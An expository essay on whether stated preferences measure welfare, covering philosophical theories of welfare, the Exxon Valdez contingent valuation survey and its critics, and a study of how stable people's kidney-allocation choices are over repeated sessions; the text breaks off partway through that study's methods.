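# Stated preferences as a guide to welfare

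## When a preference is evidence of welfare

A man with a bad cold asks his doctor for antibiotics, and the doctor, short of time, prescribes them. Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, and the pills give him a week of diarrhoea. Getting what he asked for left him worse off than if the doctor had refused.

His request is a stated preference: a ranking, choice, price or rating that a person gives when asked. Environmental agencies ask people what they would pay to protect a coastline. Health services ask which illnesses would be worst to live with, charities ask poor households what they value most, and companies that build AI systems ask users which of two responses they like better. Somebody then acts on the answers, often on the assumption that what people say they want is a fair measure of their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. (Well-being is another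 word for the same thing.)

Economists have usually trusted revealed preferences, which they infer from real choices, more than stated ones. A commuter loses nothing by exaggerating when she tells a survey that she would pay £5 more for a quieter train, but at the ticket office she would have to spend the money. That is a good reason to worry about surveys. But having to spend real money only discourages insincere answers and doesn't correct mistaken ones. The man with the cold would have revealed the same preference by buying his pills.

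### What welfare might be

Whether an answer measures welfare depends partly on what welfare is, which philosophers have not settled. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) sorts theories of welfare into three families.

According to mental-state theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains the right experiences, such as pleasure or happiness. A preference then matters as a prediction of how the person will feel, and people often predict this badly. The usual objection to these theories is that a man whose friends secretly despise him may feel as happy as a man whose friends love him, yet many people think the first man's life is going worse.

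Preference-satisfaction theories hold that your welfare consists in getting what you prefer. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not you feel anything. These theories are attractive because nobody else gets to decide what counts as a good life for you. But people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own lives. In Derek Parfit's example, you hope that a stranger's illness will be cured. If the stranger recovers years later and you never hear of it, has your own life gone better?

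According to objective-list theories, certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, are part of a good life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. On this view, a recluse who is content without friends is still missing something. Someone can therefore be thoroughly wrong about their own welfare, and there is the awkward question of who draws up the list.

### Evidence of welfare, or welfare itself

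Cost-benefit analysis, the standard method of comparing a policy's gains and losses in money, appears to need the preference-satisfaction theory. Analysts work out what people would pay for a change, treat that as a record of their preferences, and treat the preferences as their welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) rejected the theory as plainly false, since people's preferences are not always about themselves and sometimes rest on false beliefs. But they wanted to keep much of the practice. They proposed that preferences are evidence of welfare in the right circumstances, even if satisfying preferences is not what welfare consists of, and that welfare economics needs no stronger claim.

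Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even if they are well-informed or corrected in other ways. The argument, which goes back to Richard Kraut, is that a thing is good for someone because of what the thing is like, and wanting it adds nothing. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) turns this into a thought experiment: if a miracle removed a person's desire for something good and changed nothing else, the thing would still be good for her. This is convincing for clean water but much less so for membership of a chess club, which does very little for someone who has lost all interest in chess, so a defender of the preference theory has some grounds for replying.

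The evidential view holds only under conditions. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, takes three of them from Hausman's later work:

- The person has true beliefs about the available options.
- The person is a competent judge of what would serve their own well-being.
- The person is choosing with their own well-being in view.

The man with the cold had a preference that was a poor guide to his welfare because he wrongly believed the pills would cure him. Hersch also describes a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her and correctly judges that she would be better off stopping, but continues out of weakness of will. In another of Hersch's cases, a mildly hungry woman gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. There is nothing wrong with her preference, but treating it as evidence of her own welfare would lead to the false conclusion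 that she is better off without the sandwich.

Cases like the sandwich are a particular problem for revealed preference. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* uses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers water in the sense that she chose it after weighing everything, including the promise, but in another sense she prefers wine. Fanciullo calls the preference behind her choice behavioural and her liking for the wine genuine, and argues that only genuine preferences are closely linked to welfare. Choices reveal behavioural preferences, so an economist who observes Jill's choice records the wrong preference for judging her welfare, and will do so whenever duty or kindness enters into a decision.

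Surveys have an advantage here because an interviewer can ask Jill what she would enjoy, leaving the promise aside. Fanciullo doubts that this helps much. People are often mistaken about their own feelings, overlook options and reason badly, so their reports of what they genuinely prefer may be wrong too. Still, a somewhat unreliable report of what Jill would enjoy may be better evidence of her welfare than an exact report of a preference that reflects the promise.

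To judge whether the conditions hold, Hausman relies on what he calls platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to a life and illness takes away from it. People can accept these without a philosophical theory, and policy-makers can use them to check roughly whether people in a given situation tend to judge well. Hersch finds this check less useful than it looks, because if a platitude settles the matter, there was no need to ask people what they prefer. Where no platitude applies (his example is whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester), the policy-maker has to extrapolate from situations where people judged well to ones that seem similar. Hersch is willing to grant the extrapolation, but objects that the same reasoning would equally support using life-satisfaction surveys or objective measures such as life expectancy. When these support different policies, the evidential view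 gives no reason to favour preferences.

In a closely related criticism, Sarch argued in 2015 that even if self-interested preferences are *some* evidence of welfare, Hausman and McPherson still needed to show that this evidence is reliable enough to act on, or at least the best available. It is hard to see how to show this in general. Checking how well preferences indicate welfare requires some other way of assessing welfare, and the evidential view was meant to spare economists from having to say what welfare is.

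However, this criticism matters most where the three theories disagree, as they do about the recluse, because a survey of preferences cannot settle the disagreement. All three imply that the man with the cold is worse off, so one can say so without choosing between them. The conditions also fail often. Hausman (2022) concedes this in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, accepting that behavioural economics, which studies how people actually choose, has undermined the old habit of simply deferring to people's preferences.

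### What people would want if they knew more

A natural reply is that the man with the cold really wanted to get better, not to take antibiotics, and would have asked for something else if he had known what antibiotics do. An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had the relevant facts and reasoned soundly. On this view, welfare can still be preference satisfaction, provided that informed preferences replace actual ones.

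The most ambitious standard for an informed preference is that the person has all the information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli calls such preferences ideal and thinks the theory built on them is untenable. Someone choosing between life as a nurse and life as a monk would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and it is far from clear that one mind could know both without either experience changing how the other looks. Don Loeb objected that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that the counterpart's motives would hardly bear on that person's good. Connie Rosati worried that the actual person might see no reason to defer to such a counterpart.

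Peter Railton's version avoids part of this problem because it is based on what the informed self, acting as an adviser, would want *for* the actual, uninformed one. But the informed self is hypothetical, so nobody can ask what it would want. Sarch also pointed out that if full information includes the true theory of welfare, the account is circular, because it defines what is good for you as whatever someone who knew what was good for you would pick.

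Fumagalli rejects both actual and ideal preferences as guides to welfare and defends a standard between them. He argues that preferences can be more or less informed and consistent, and that a patient can have an informed preference about a drug without a pharmacology degree. Researchers also don't need to guess what a perfectly rational version of the patient would say. Instead, he borrows a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Researchers collect the choices a person makes in different settings and discard those that rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. If, in the remaining choices, the person never picks B when A is available, researchers count A as better for them. If the person sometimes picks A and sometimes B, researchers leave the question open.

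*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* retells Bernheim's example of Simon, who would sell his football ticket for €20 when his career is on his mind and for €30 when he is thinking about the match. He would want €100 if he wrongly believed that he had a seat, when he has to stand. The €100 doesn't count because it depends on a false belief. The ticket is therefore worth between €20 and €30 to him, and getting one for €10 would make him better off.

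The range is not always so helpful. The same article describes an energy-saving appliance that is equally likely to leave its owner €1,500 better off or €1,000 worse off. If he gives losses and gains equal weight, the purchase is worth €250 to him. If he counts losses double, as people often do when they compare a gamble with what they already have, it is worth minus €250. Neither attitude is a factual error, so the method gives a range from minus €250 to €250, which doesn't show whether the purchase is good for him.

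Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the whole project of recovering people's "true" preferences. They argue that it assumes a flawless chooser inside each person, whose wishes are distorted when the person acts, and that psychology offers no support for one. Fumagalli answers that his theory sets conditions on preferences and makes no claim about the mental processes that produce them. This seems right as a defence of Bernheim and Rangel's method, which removes only plain mistakes and accepts the remaining ambiguity.

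Fumagalli's positive argument is more open to objection. He says that satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to serve people better than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. That is surely true, but it is a claim about how reliably preferences indicate welfare, and Hausman and McPherson could accept it. Fumagalli also lets the standard for being informed vary with the person and the choice. It is hard to decide when a patient knows enough without some idea of what would be good for the patient, which is much the same objection he raises against the evidential view.

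The dispute matters less for survey design than one might expect, because both camps would have the designer give people the facts, check that they understand them, and discount answers based on errors.

Information does less to correct a preference that hardship has shaped. An adaptive preference forms when a person adjusts their wants to limited options, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour (hence the title of Jon Elster's 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*). A woman who never had the chance of an education may say that she does not want one, even after someone explains exactly what schools offer. A simple preference theory implies that she is missing nothing, while an objective list theory implies that she is missing a great deal. Some adjustment of this kind is sensible, and philosophers dispute when, if ever, it entitles outsiders to discount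 what a person says about her own life.

### Deferring to people without a theory

One could also leave open what welfare is and ask what a government may legitimately do. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued in 2015 that policy must not impose an outside standard of well-being on people, and so should go by what those people value. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. Because it is a claim about legitimacy, it could be correct even if an objective-list theory of welfare were true. By values they mean fairly robust attitudes that a person treats as reasons for acting. An office worker who takes the lift every morning may still value being fit, and on this view policy should give weight to that value.

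This is a stronger reason for deference than the claim that people know best, because it holds even though they often do not. But it also has a practical problem, because large policies can change people's values. When Ljubljana announced a plan in 2007 that included a car-free city centre, many residents objected, but approval was high once the cars had gone. Perhaps people simply learned that their fears were groundless. But if living in the new centre changed what they cared about, a government that defers to residents' values has to say whether it means their values before or after the change.

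Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, goes further and doesn't try to identify people's preferences. He starts from evidence that they are unstable. When people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. In his own example, he is thirsty on a hot day and sees a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks in a shop. He buys one although he normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he would have walked past if the cans had been on a lower shelf. The purchase doesn't reflect a stable preference, but Sugden says that he still values being able to make it, and that this judgement is stable.

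He tests the idea on a harder case. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and he can later sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy he likes risk and values the ticket at more than £11, but when he is happy he values it at less than £9. His moods come at random. If he is unhappy first and happy afterwards, he will buy the ticket and then sell it back, which leaves him with no ticket and £2 less.

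If an economist treats the two moods as two selves and adds up their interests, Joe does best when somebody takes away either the option to buy or the option to sell, whatever weight each self gets. Sugden responds by comparing menus. One menu is at least as good as another if, for every item on the other, it contains something that Joe would rank at least as high in any mood he might be in. A menu of "sell or hold" then beats "hold" alone, because a happy Joe would rather sell. The chance to throw away £2 would add nothing to Joe's menu if it were offered in a single step. It counts in his favour only because it comes in two steps, each of which he wanted to take at the time.

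Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the rule. Another uncomfortable consequence, which Sugden acknowledges in a note, is that the rule gives no value to a chance to restrict one's own later choices. Yet he also says that a drinker might reasonably support laws limiting what people can decide while drunk, and sets such cases aside as exceptions. Fanciullo objects that if opportunity itself is what matters, a population that slept through its whole life with every option open would be doing as well as one that used its options. He thinks opportunities are good because of what people get from them.

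Sugden's approach is also limited in scope. He claims that competitive markets provide this freedom well for private goods, and for people who own something that others want to buy. But people can't each choose how polluted a coastline will be. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and asking people is one of the few ways to find out what they think.

### Three uses of an answer

Much of the confusion about stated preferences comes from using the same answer for different purposes. When a health service asks patients which treatment left them better off, it is using their answers as evidence of welfare, so all the points above about knowledge, judgement and self-interest apply.

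A patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds is exercising a right to decide. Even if her doctors are certain that she is making a terrible mistake, they should check that she understands what will happen and that nobody is forcing her, and then accept her decision. Similarly, for collective decisions, Hersch notes that one might want an elected government to satisfy people's preferences because its job is to carry out the will of the people, without making any claim about their welfare.

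People also use surveys to express moral or political judgements about others. *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed* (Johansson-Stenman, 2002) cites work by Russel and colleagues, who asked people to value a forest recreation area and then asked about their motives. More than 80% had given "much weight" to the forest's plants and animals, even when the wording invited them to think of their private interests. Fewer than half had given much weight to other visitors. Johansson-Stenman remarks that, on the standard economic assumption, nobody should have valued nature for its own sake. He thinks that a government should take such views seriously. But if a respondent offers £20 to protect penguins she will never see, an analyst who records the £20 as a gain in her welfare has misread her answer. She was judging what ought to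 happen to the penguins, and other people can dispute that judgement.

Stated preferences can be poor evidence of welfare for five reasons. A person may answer differently on another day or when the question is worded differently, sometimes because they formed the preference only during the interview. The answer may rest on ignorance, or it may be an adaptation to having few options. It may result from outside influence, such as that of a party leader, a broadcaster or a chatbot. Finally, some of the people whose welfare is at stake may be missing from the answers because they have died, cannot communicate or were never surveyed. An answer that is unreliable for one purpose can still serve another. For example, a vote cast in ignorance is poor evidence of what would be good for the voter, but it is still a valid vote.

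## The survey that priced the Exxon Valdez oil spill

On the night of 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez left the shipping lanes off Valdez, Alaska, to avoid icebergs, struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Alaska and the federal government sued Exxon for the damage to natural resources. They needed a dollar figure for that damage, but much of it had no market price.

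Some people had lost fishing and boating trips, and economists can estimate what a trip is worth from what people usually spend to get there. But most Americans had never been to the Sound, and the spill distressed many of them anyway. Economists call the value that people place on something they don't use its passive use value. Someone may value knowing that sea otters are alive, for example, without spending anything on it. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) explains that passive use can't be observed in people's behaviour, so the only way to measure its value is to ask them.

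In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use. It also found no justification for an Interior Department rule that ranked contingent valuation last among methods of assessing damage. Alaska commissioned a contingent valuation survey, which asks people what they would pay for a good that has no market price.

### Forty minutes and a vote

Carson and colleagues worked on the questionnaire for 18 months, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and completed just over 1,000 interviews, a response rate of 75%. Neither they nor the respondents knew that Alaska was the client. (Asked to guess at the end, 42% of respondents named Exxon or the oil companies.)

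Interviewers spent nearly half of each 40-minute interview explaining the situation with maps and photographs. They told respondents that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that the real toll was between 75,000 and 150,000, that no bird species was in danger of extinction and that the populations should recover within three to five years. The researchers left out pictures of oiled birds. When they had no theoretical or methodological reason to prefer one design to another, they chose the one likely to produce the lower estimate.

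The interviewer then described a plan. For ten years, until all tankers had double hulls, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound to prevent accidents and contain any spilled oil. Oil companies and households would both pay a one-time tax towards the cost. The interviewer read out some reasons for voting against the plan, for example that a household might have more important uses for the money, and then asked how the respondent would vote if the plan cost their household a stated amount.

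The researchers randomly assigned each household one of four versions of the questionnaire, which priced the plan at $10, $30, $60 or $120. At $10, 67% of households voted for the plan, compared with 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could read these percentages as a demand curve. If 34% vote yes at $120, then about 34% of households value the plan at $120 or more.

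People who voted yes at $30 were then asked about $60, and those who voted no were asked about $10, so a yes followed by a no put a person's limit between $30 and $60. The researchers counted "not sure" as no, fitted a smooth curve to the answers and found that it crossed 50% at about $30. They multiplied this median by the number of English-speaking households, roughly 90 million, and got $2.8 billion.

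The median is the price at which the plan would just win a referendum. Cost-benefit analysis adds up everybody's gains, so it requires the mean, which is higher because a minority would pay a great deal. The lowest mean consistent with the answers is $53.60, which gives a total of $4.87 billion. One of the fitted curves has a mean of $79.20, which gives $7.19 billion. Even if every answer is accepted, the same thousand interviews support totals from under $3 billion, using the median, to over $7 billion.

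Some no votes were protests rather than valuations. About 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the whole plan, and someone who votes no for that reason may still care a great deal about the Sound. Adjusting for these protests raised the median to $37.

### Three billion dollars or four million

In *Contingent Valuation*, Richard Carson (2012), who led the survey, rounded its result to $3 billion and compared it with an estimate of only $4 million for direct economic losses, by Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden. The $4 million covers the recreation days that people lost in Prince William Sound. It excludes people who stayed at home, and it excludes commercial fishing because fishermen brought their own claims. The $3 billion covers nearly every household in the country at $30 each, so a little concern per household adds up to billions.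 It also measures something slightly different, the value of preventing a second spill.

Neither figure measures how much worse Americans' lives went because of the spill. The smaller one leaves out real distress, and the larger one, like the £20 offered for the penguins, probably includes moral judgements about what people owed the animals.

The case never went to trial. Exxon paid $1 billion in damages and restitution, and spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration. Carson adds the two and describes a settlement of about $3 billion, but this sum can't confirm the survey's estimate, even though the two match, because it was negotiated. The Coast Guard adopted a programme much like the one in the questionnaire. A tanker later lost steering and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away.

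Exxon hired economists too, and it is hard to find a disinterested party in this literature. Exxon funded a 1992 conference where the general verdict was that contingent valuation was unreliable. It also paid for the experiments that Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) ran at the Research Triangle Institute and reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. One member of that team, Kevin Boyle, had first worked for the government's lawyers, then swapped sides with an economist whom Exxon's lawyers had hired. Boyle writes that Exxon put no pressure on the team over what to study. William Desvousges recalls that Exxon had sent its economists a list of research ideas and that the team responded to several. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, BP paid for a new round of critical research. Whitehead (2024), who was a consultant for the State of Florida, describes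 that round in *They doth protest too much, methinks*.

NOAA, the federal agency writing the rules for oil-spill claims, asked the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to chair a review panel. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-conducted surveys could be reliable enough to be "the starting point of a judicial process" if they followed strict guidelines. The Alaska survey had already followed most of them. The main exception was a test of whether people will pay more to protect more of the environment, which the panel required partly because of one of the Exxon-funded experiments.

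This did not satisfy the critics. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman (not Daniel Hausman, the philosopher who defends the evidential view) called the method hopeless. He listed three problems that, in his view, two decades of research had failed to solve.

### Saying more than one would pay

The first problem is hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to say they would pay more than they actually do. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues, which both sides cite, covered 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. In the median comparison, the hypothetical figure was 35% higher. An older set of field experiments with deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin found overstatements of 25%, 33% and zero.

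If the Alaska respondents exaggerated by 35%, the $2.8 billion estimate would fall to about $2.1 billion, which is still about 500 times the recreation estimate.

Carson doubts that the 35% applies to good surveys. In many of these experiments, researchers repeatedly tell one group of students that their answers will have no effect on anything. If respondents instead think that the government may act on the results, and that everyone will have to pay the tax if it does, they gain nothing by lying. A household does best by voting yes if it would rather have the plan than its $30, and no if it would rather keep the money. Donations are different, because someone who wants a wetland saved has a reason to promise a generous amount so that the appeal goes ahead, and then leave the giving to others.

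The logic is sound, but it depends on respondents believing that their answers could affect what happens. Alaska's interviewers introduced their visit as a study of people's views on current issues, and it isn't obvious why anyone would have expected the study to influence the Coast Guard.

Carson also reports 616 comparisons, from 83 studies, between survey estimates and estimates that economists had inferred from what people did. The survey estimates averaged 89% of the others. But these studies concerned things that people use, such as fishing sites, so they provide little evidence about passive use. Ballots provide a closer test. In the few American cases where a survey used nearly the same wording as a ballot proposition, it predicted the vote well, and underestimated support if researchers counted "don't know" as no.

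### The price of giving something up

Alaska's survey asked what people would pay to prevent another spill. It arguably should have asked what compensation they would have accepted for the damage, because the public already owned the Sound. Carson and colleagues agree that compensation is the proper measure of the loss, but they found that people don't take such questions seriously because they don't believe they personally have a clean coastline to sell.

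On a simple economic view, the two amounts should be close. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let them trade for real money. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay only about $2.25 to $2.75. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that the selling price was on average about seven times the buying price, with the widest gaps for goods that people don't normally trade. Some people refuse to name a price, for example when researchers ask them to trade lives for money.

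Carson replies in part that standard theory predicts a large gap for public goods with no close substitute. Your income limits what you can pay but not what you can demand, and if nothing in the shops could replace an unspoiled Sound, only a very large sum would make up for losing it. This can't explain the gap for the mugs, because the campus shop sold them. The more likely explanation there is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it. Carson adds that Horowitz and McConnell found similar gaps in real and hypothetical trades, so a better questionnaire would not remove them.

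The gap would have helped Alaska in court, because it implies that $2.8 billion was too low. But it also makes welfare harder to measure. Neither answer involves a mistake of fact, so Bernheim and Rangel's method would keep both. At the average ratio of seven, the value per household would range from roughly $30 to $210.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Carson complains that readers imagine a researcher walking up to people in a shopping mall and asking what they would pay to save a sea otter. The most famous experiment against contingent valuation was fairly close to that. Desvousges and colleagues had shoppers at two malls fill in a questionnaire that asked what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl land and die. One group read that covering the ponds would prevent 2,000 deaths, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

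The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Economists call this result scope insensitivity, and Kahneman and Knetsch have suggested that it arises because people are paying for moral satisfaction. On their account, a respondent pictures a duck covered in oil and decides that $25 is a decent contribution, with little regard for the number of ducks.

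Carson objects that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. An ecologist might not see much difference between these either. Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment, again in a shopping mall, with losses of 1% and 10%, and people said they would pay substantially more to prevent the larger loss.

This criticism of the questionnaire is fair but limited. The small percentages gave the shoppers a reason to answer alike if they cared about the survival of the species, but if they cared about ducks dying in oil, 200,000 deaths are a hundred times worse than 2,000, however many ducks are left. We can't tell from the answers which they had in mind, and perhaps many of them had not thought about it. The groups also had fewer than 300 people each, and Desvousges and colleagues calculate that the slightly higher average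 for 200,000 birds might have been statistically significant if the groups had been at least twice as large. But even if it were significant, a rise of a few dollars would be tiny for a hundred times as many birds.

More careful surveys can avoid scope insensitivity. Carson counts 30 experiments in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and the groups offered more would pay more. In two large ones with face-to-face interviews, about DDT on the seabed off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme. Whether "almost twice" is enough depends on how quickly the value people place on additional protection falls, and nobody can measure that without another survey.

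The critics therefore proposed a stricter test. If a household would pay $40 for one clean-up and, once it has that, $30 for a second, it should pay $70 for the two together. Diamond and Hausman wrote in a 1994 article, *Contingent Valuation*, that they knew of no survey that had passed tests of this kind. Carson answers that people also fail the test with ordinary purchases, and cites an experiment in which students failed it with coffee and pizza.

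The argument then turned to the panel's wording, since it had warned against "inadequate responsiveness" to scope without saying what would be adequate. Whitehead notes that the panel members later said "plausible" was the better term. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train found that only a little over a third of studies clearly passed the ordinary scope test. They also applied their stricter criteria to a survey by David Chapman and others and judged it inadequate. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied that the critics had misread the scenarios and that the criteria could not be applied to them.

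Whitehead calls the count of passes and failures superficial, and gives one of his own papers as an example. The manuscript showed that the result passed under some statistical assumptions and failed under others. A referee dismissed that analysis as "nonsense", the editor agreed, and the published version reports only one specification, which passed. The example supports Whitehead's complaint, but it also suggests that published results may make the method look better than it is.

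In 2015, with funding from BP, Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran their own adding-up test and reported that contingent valuation failed. In Whitehead's reanalysis, the values of the programme's parts sum to $1,114, while the estimate for the whole ranges from $234 to $2,062. The data are too imprecise to show whether the method passes or fails the test.

In their reply to Hausman, *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), including Whitehead, argue that he chose his evidence selectively and that it makes no sense to dismiss a method while so much about it is unresolved. They don't claim that the method has been vindicated.

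### Two bets

Hausman suspects the deeper problem is that respondents often have no stable preferences and are "inventing their answers on the fly". The best evidence for this comes from gambling experiments.

In a study that Amos Tversky and Thaler described in 1990, people considered two bets, one with an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and the other with a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose between them, 71% took the first bet, but when asked to put a price on each, 67% priced the second higher. At least 38% must therefore have chosen the first bet but priced the second higher, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing.

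Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, ran similar experiments in 1979, hoping to discredit the finding. They paid people real money based on their decisions, and the reversals persisted.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, the psychologists who first demonstrated the effect, concluded more generally that people often have no preference before the interviewer asks for one. Instead, people construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question produces a different preference.

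Another explanation, from Carson, is that survey formats produce different answers because they give people different incentives. This accounts well for donation pledges and tax votes, but much less well for the bets, where people contradicted themselves even though money was at stake.

*Anomalies or Expected Behaviors?* (Lades, Zawojska and colleagues, 2022) defends surveys differently, by showing that many of their oddities also occur in ordinary life. The amount people say they will pay for cleaner air depends on how polluted the air is on the day of the survey, but the day's weather also affects what they buy in shops. The first price respondents hear influences their answers, much as the minimum payment on a credit-card bill influences customers. This is a good answer to anyone who distrusts surveys but trusts sales figures. However, it gives reason to worry about the sales figures without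 making survey answers better evidence of welfare.

### What governments do with it

Governments have continued to use contingent valuation. According to Carson, by 2012 researchers had done thousands of studies in more than 130 countries, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the method to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* notes that the method is explicitly recognised in the damage rules for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites. Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, permits stated preferences but favours revealed ones, other things being equal. An executive order of January 2025 reinstated the circular's 2003 version. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book also accepts surveys where market prices are unavailable.

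Officials rely on these surveys most where they have no other evidence, which is also where the answers are hardest to check. Carson defends them on the grounds that the alternative is to value passive use at zero, which is surely wrong. Diamond and Hausman would rather have no number than a bad one. That position makes sense for a legislature, which can decide to protect a coastline without first pricing it, but not for a court that has to award damages.

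### Bad questions and missing preferences

Hypothetical bias is mostly a fault in how researchers ask their questions. Someone who exaggerates may still have a definite preference, and changing the incentives can lead them to report it more honestly.

Scope insensitivity can come from an unclear survey or from respondents' own attitudes. The bird questionnaire was ambiguous, and clearer surveys got more sensible answers. But if people read a clear description and still give the same figure for a small programme and a huge one, they may have only a general feeling that something should be done. Or they may really not want more. For example, Carson suggests that people might welcome a few more wolves but object to a lot more.

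People demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it even in experiments with real mugs and real money, so the gap isn't a fault of surveys. A person can do this consistently, so the gap doesn't prove that preferences are missing. It does mean that the thing's value to them depends on whether they already own it.

Preference reversal is the strongest evidence of a missing preference, because the bets are simple and clearly described and the same people still rank them in opposite orders. But the two bets are worth fairly similar amounts on average, about $3.56 and $4.44. Probably few people would waver between a likely $4 and a likely $400. Similarly, a respondent might firmly favour the escort ships at $10, firmly oppose them at $500, and have no settled view at $60.

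Carson and colleagues' surveys in Ohio gave statistically indistinguishable results at three points over a year, and a national repeat two years later gave almost the same estimate as the original. But each survey questioned a new sample of people. If the same interview leads people to construct the same sort of answer, the overall results will match even if nobody had a preference beforehand. The overall results can also stay steady while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, which researchers can detect only by questioning the same people again.

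A preference can have value even if someone forms it during an interview. Jurors, for example, are supposed to form their view of a case during the trial. By the time the Alaska respondents voted, they knew more about the spill than most Americans did, so their answers were probably closer to informed preferences than a quick poll's would have been. But the $30 figure then reflects what roughly a thousand people would pay after a twenty-minute lesson, and reaching $2.8 billion requires assuming the same of some 90 million households that never had the lesson.

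## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked the same people several times over about a week who should get a kidney, to see whether individuals stand by their stated preferences.

There are fewer donor kidneys than patients who need one, and some computer scientists want the software that allocates them to reflect the public's moral views. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) showed how this might work. They asked people to choose between hypothetical patients, inferred from the choices how much each feature of a patient mattered, and put the resulting weights into an allocation algorithm. They did not recommend using those weights on real patients, and thought patients, donors and surgeons should have a say first. But anyone who relies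 on asking people once is also assuming that they would answer the same way next week.

In Keswani and colleagues' study, participants chose which of two patients should get the only kidney available. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, weekly work hours after the operation, alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, convictions for violent crime, weight, and the risk of rejecting the kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited people to five sessions, on average about two days apart. The full series typically took a little over eight days, and at most two weeks.

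Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise them. Some of these pairs were meant to be easy. In one, Patient A would gain 15 years of life and Patient B only 10, but B did better on all seven other features. In the hardest pairs, four features favoured each patient. For example, A had waited longer, would work more hours, had no convictions while B had two, and was of normal weight while B was underweight. But B had four children while A had two, would gain 15 years rather than 10, did not drink, and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

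Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one of the patients was certain to reject the kidney. The results cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom did so in all five. People who come back for a third session are probably more conscientious than people who drop out, so the general public may be less consistent than this group.

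### Changed answers and changed rules

The first measure, response stability, concerns a single repeated pair:

response stability = times the participant chose their usual patient ÷ times they saw the pair

A participant's usual patient is the one they chose more often. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks Patient A seven times has a response stability of 0.7. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a participant who tossed a coin every time would usually score higher, because one patient tends to be chosen more often by chance. Over ten tosses, the average score would be about 0.62.

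Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on the hard pairs. Boerstler and colleagues had reported similar figures in 2024 from smaller kidney allocation studies with fewer than 50 participants. Those participants changed around 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial pairs.

This is much more consistent than some survey answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the respondent has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Most of the kidney participants evidently had some view about which patient should come first.

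The second measure, model stability, is meant to detect a change in a person's whole pattern of choice. For each session separately, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model that finds the weights on the eight features that best reproduce the participant's 60 choices. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 new random pairs, and counted how often the predictions agreed. Since two unrelated models would agree on many pairs by chance, they corrected for that:

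model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

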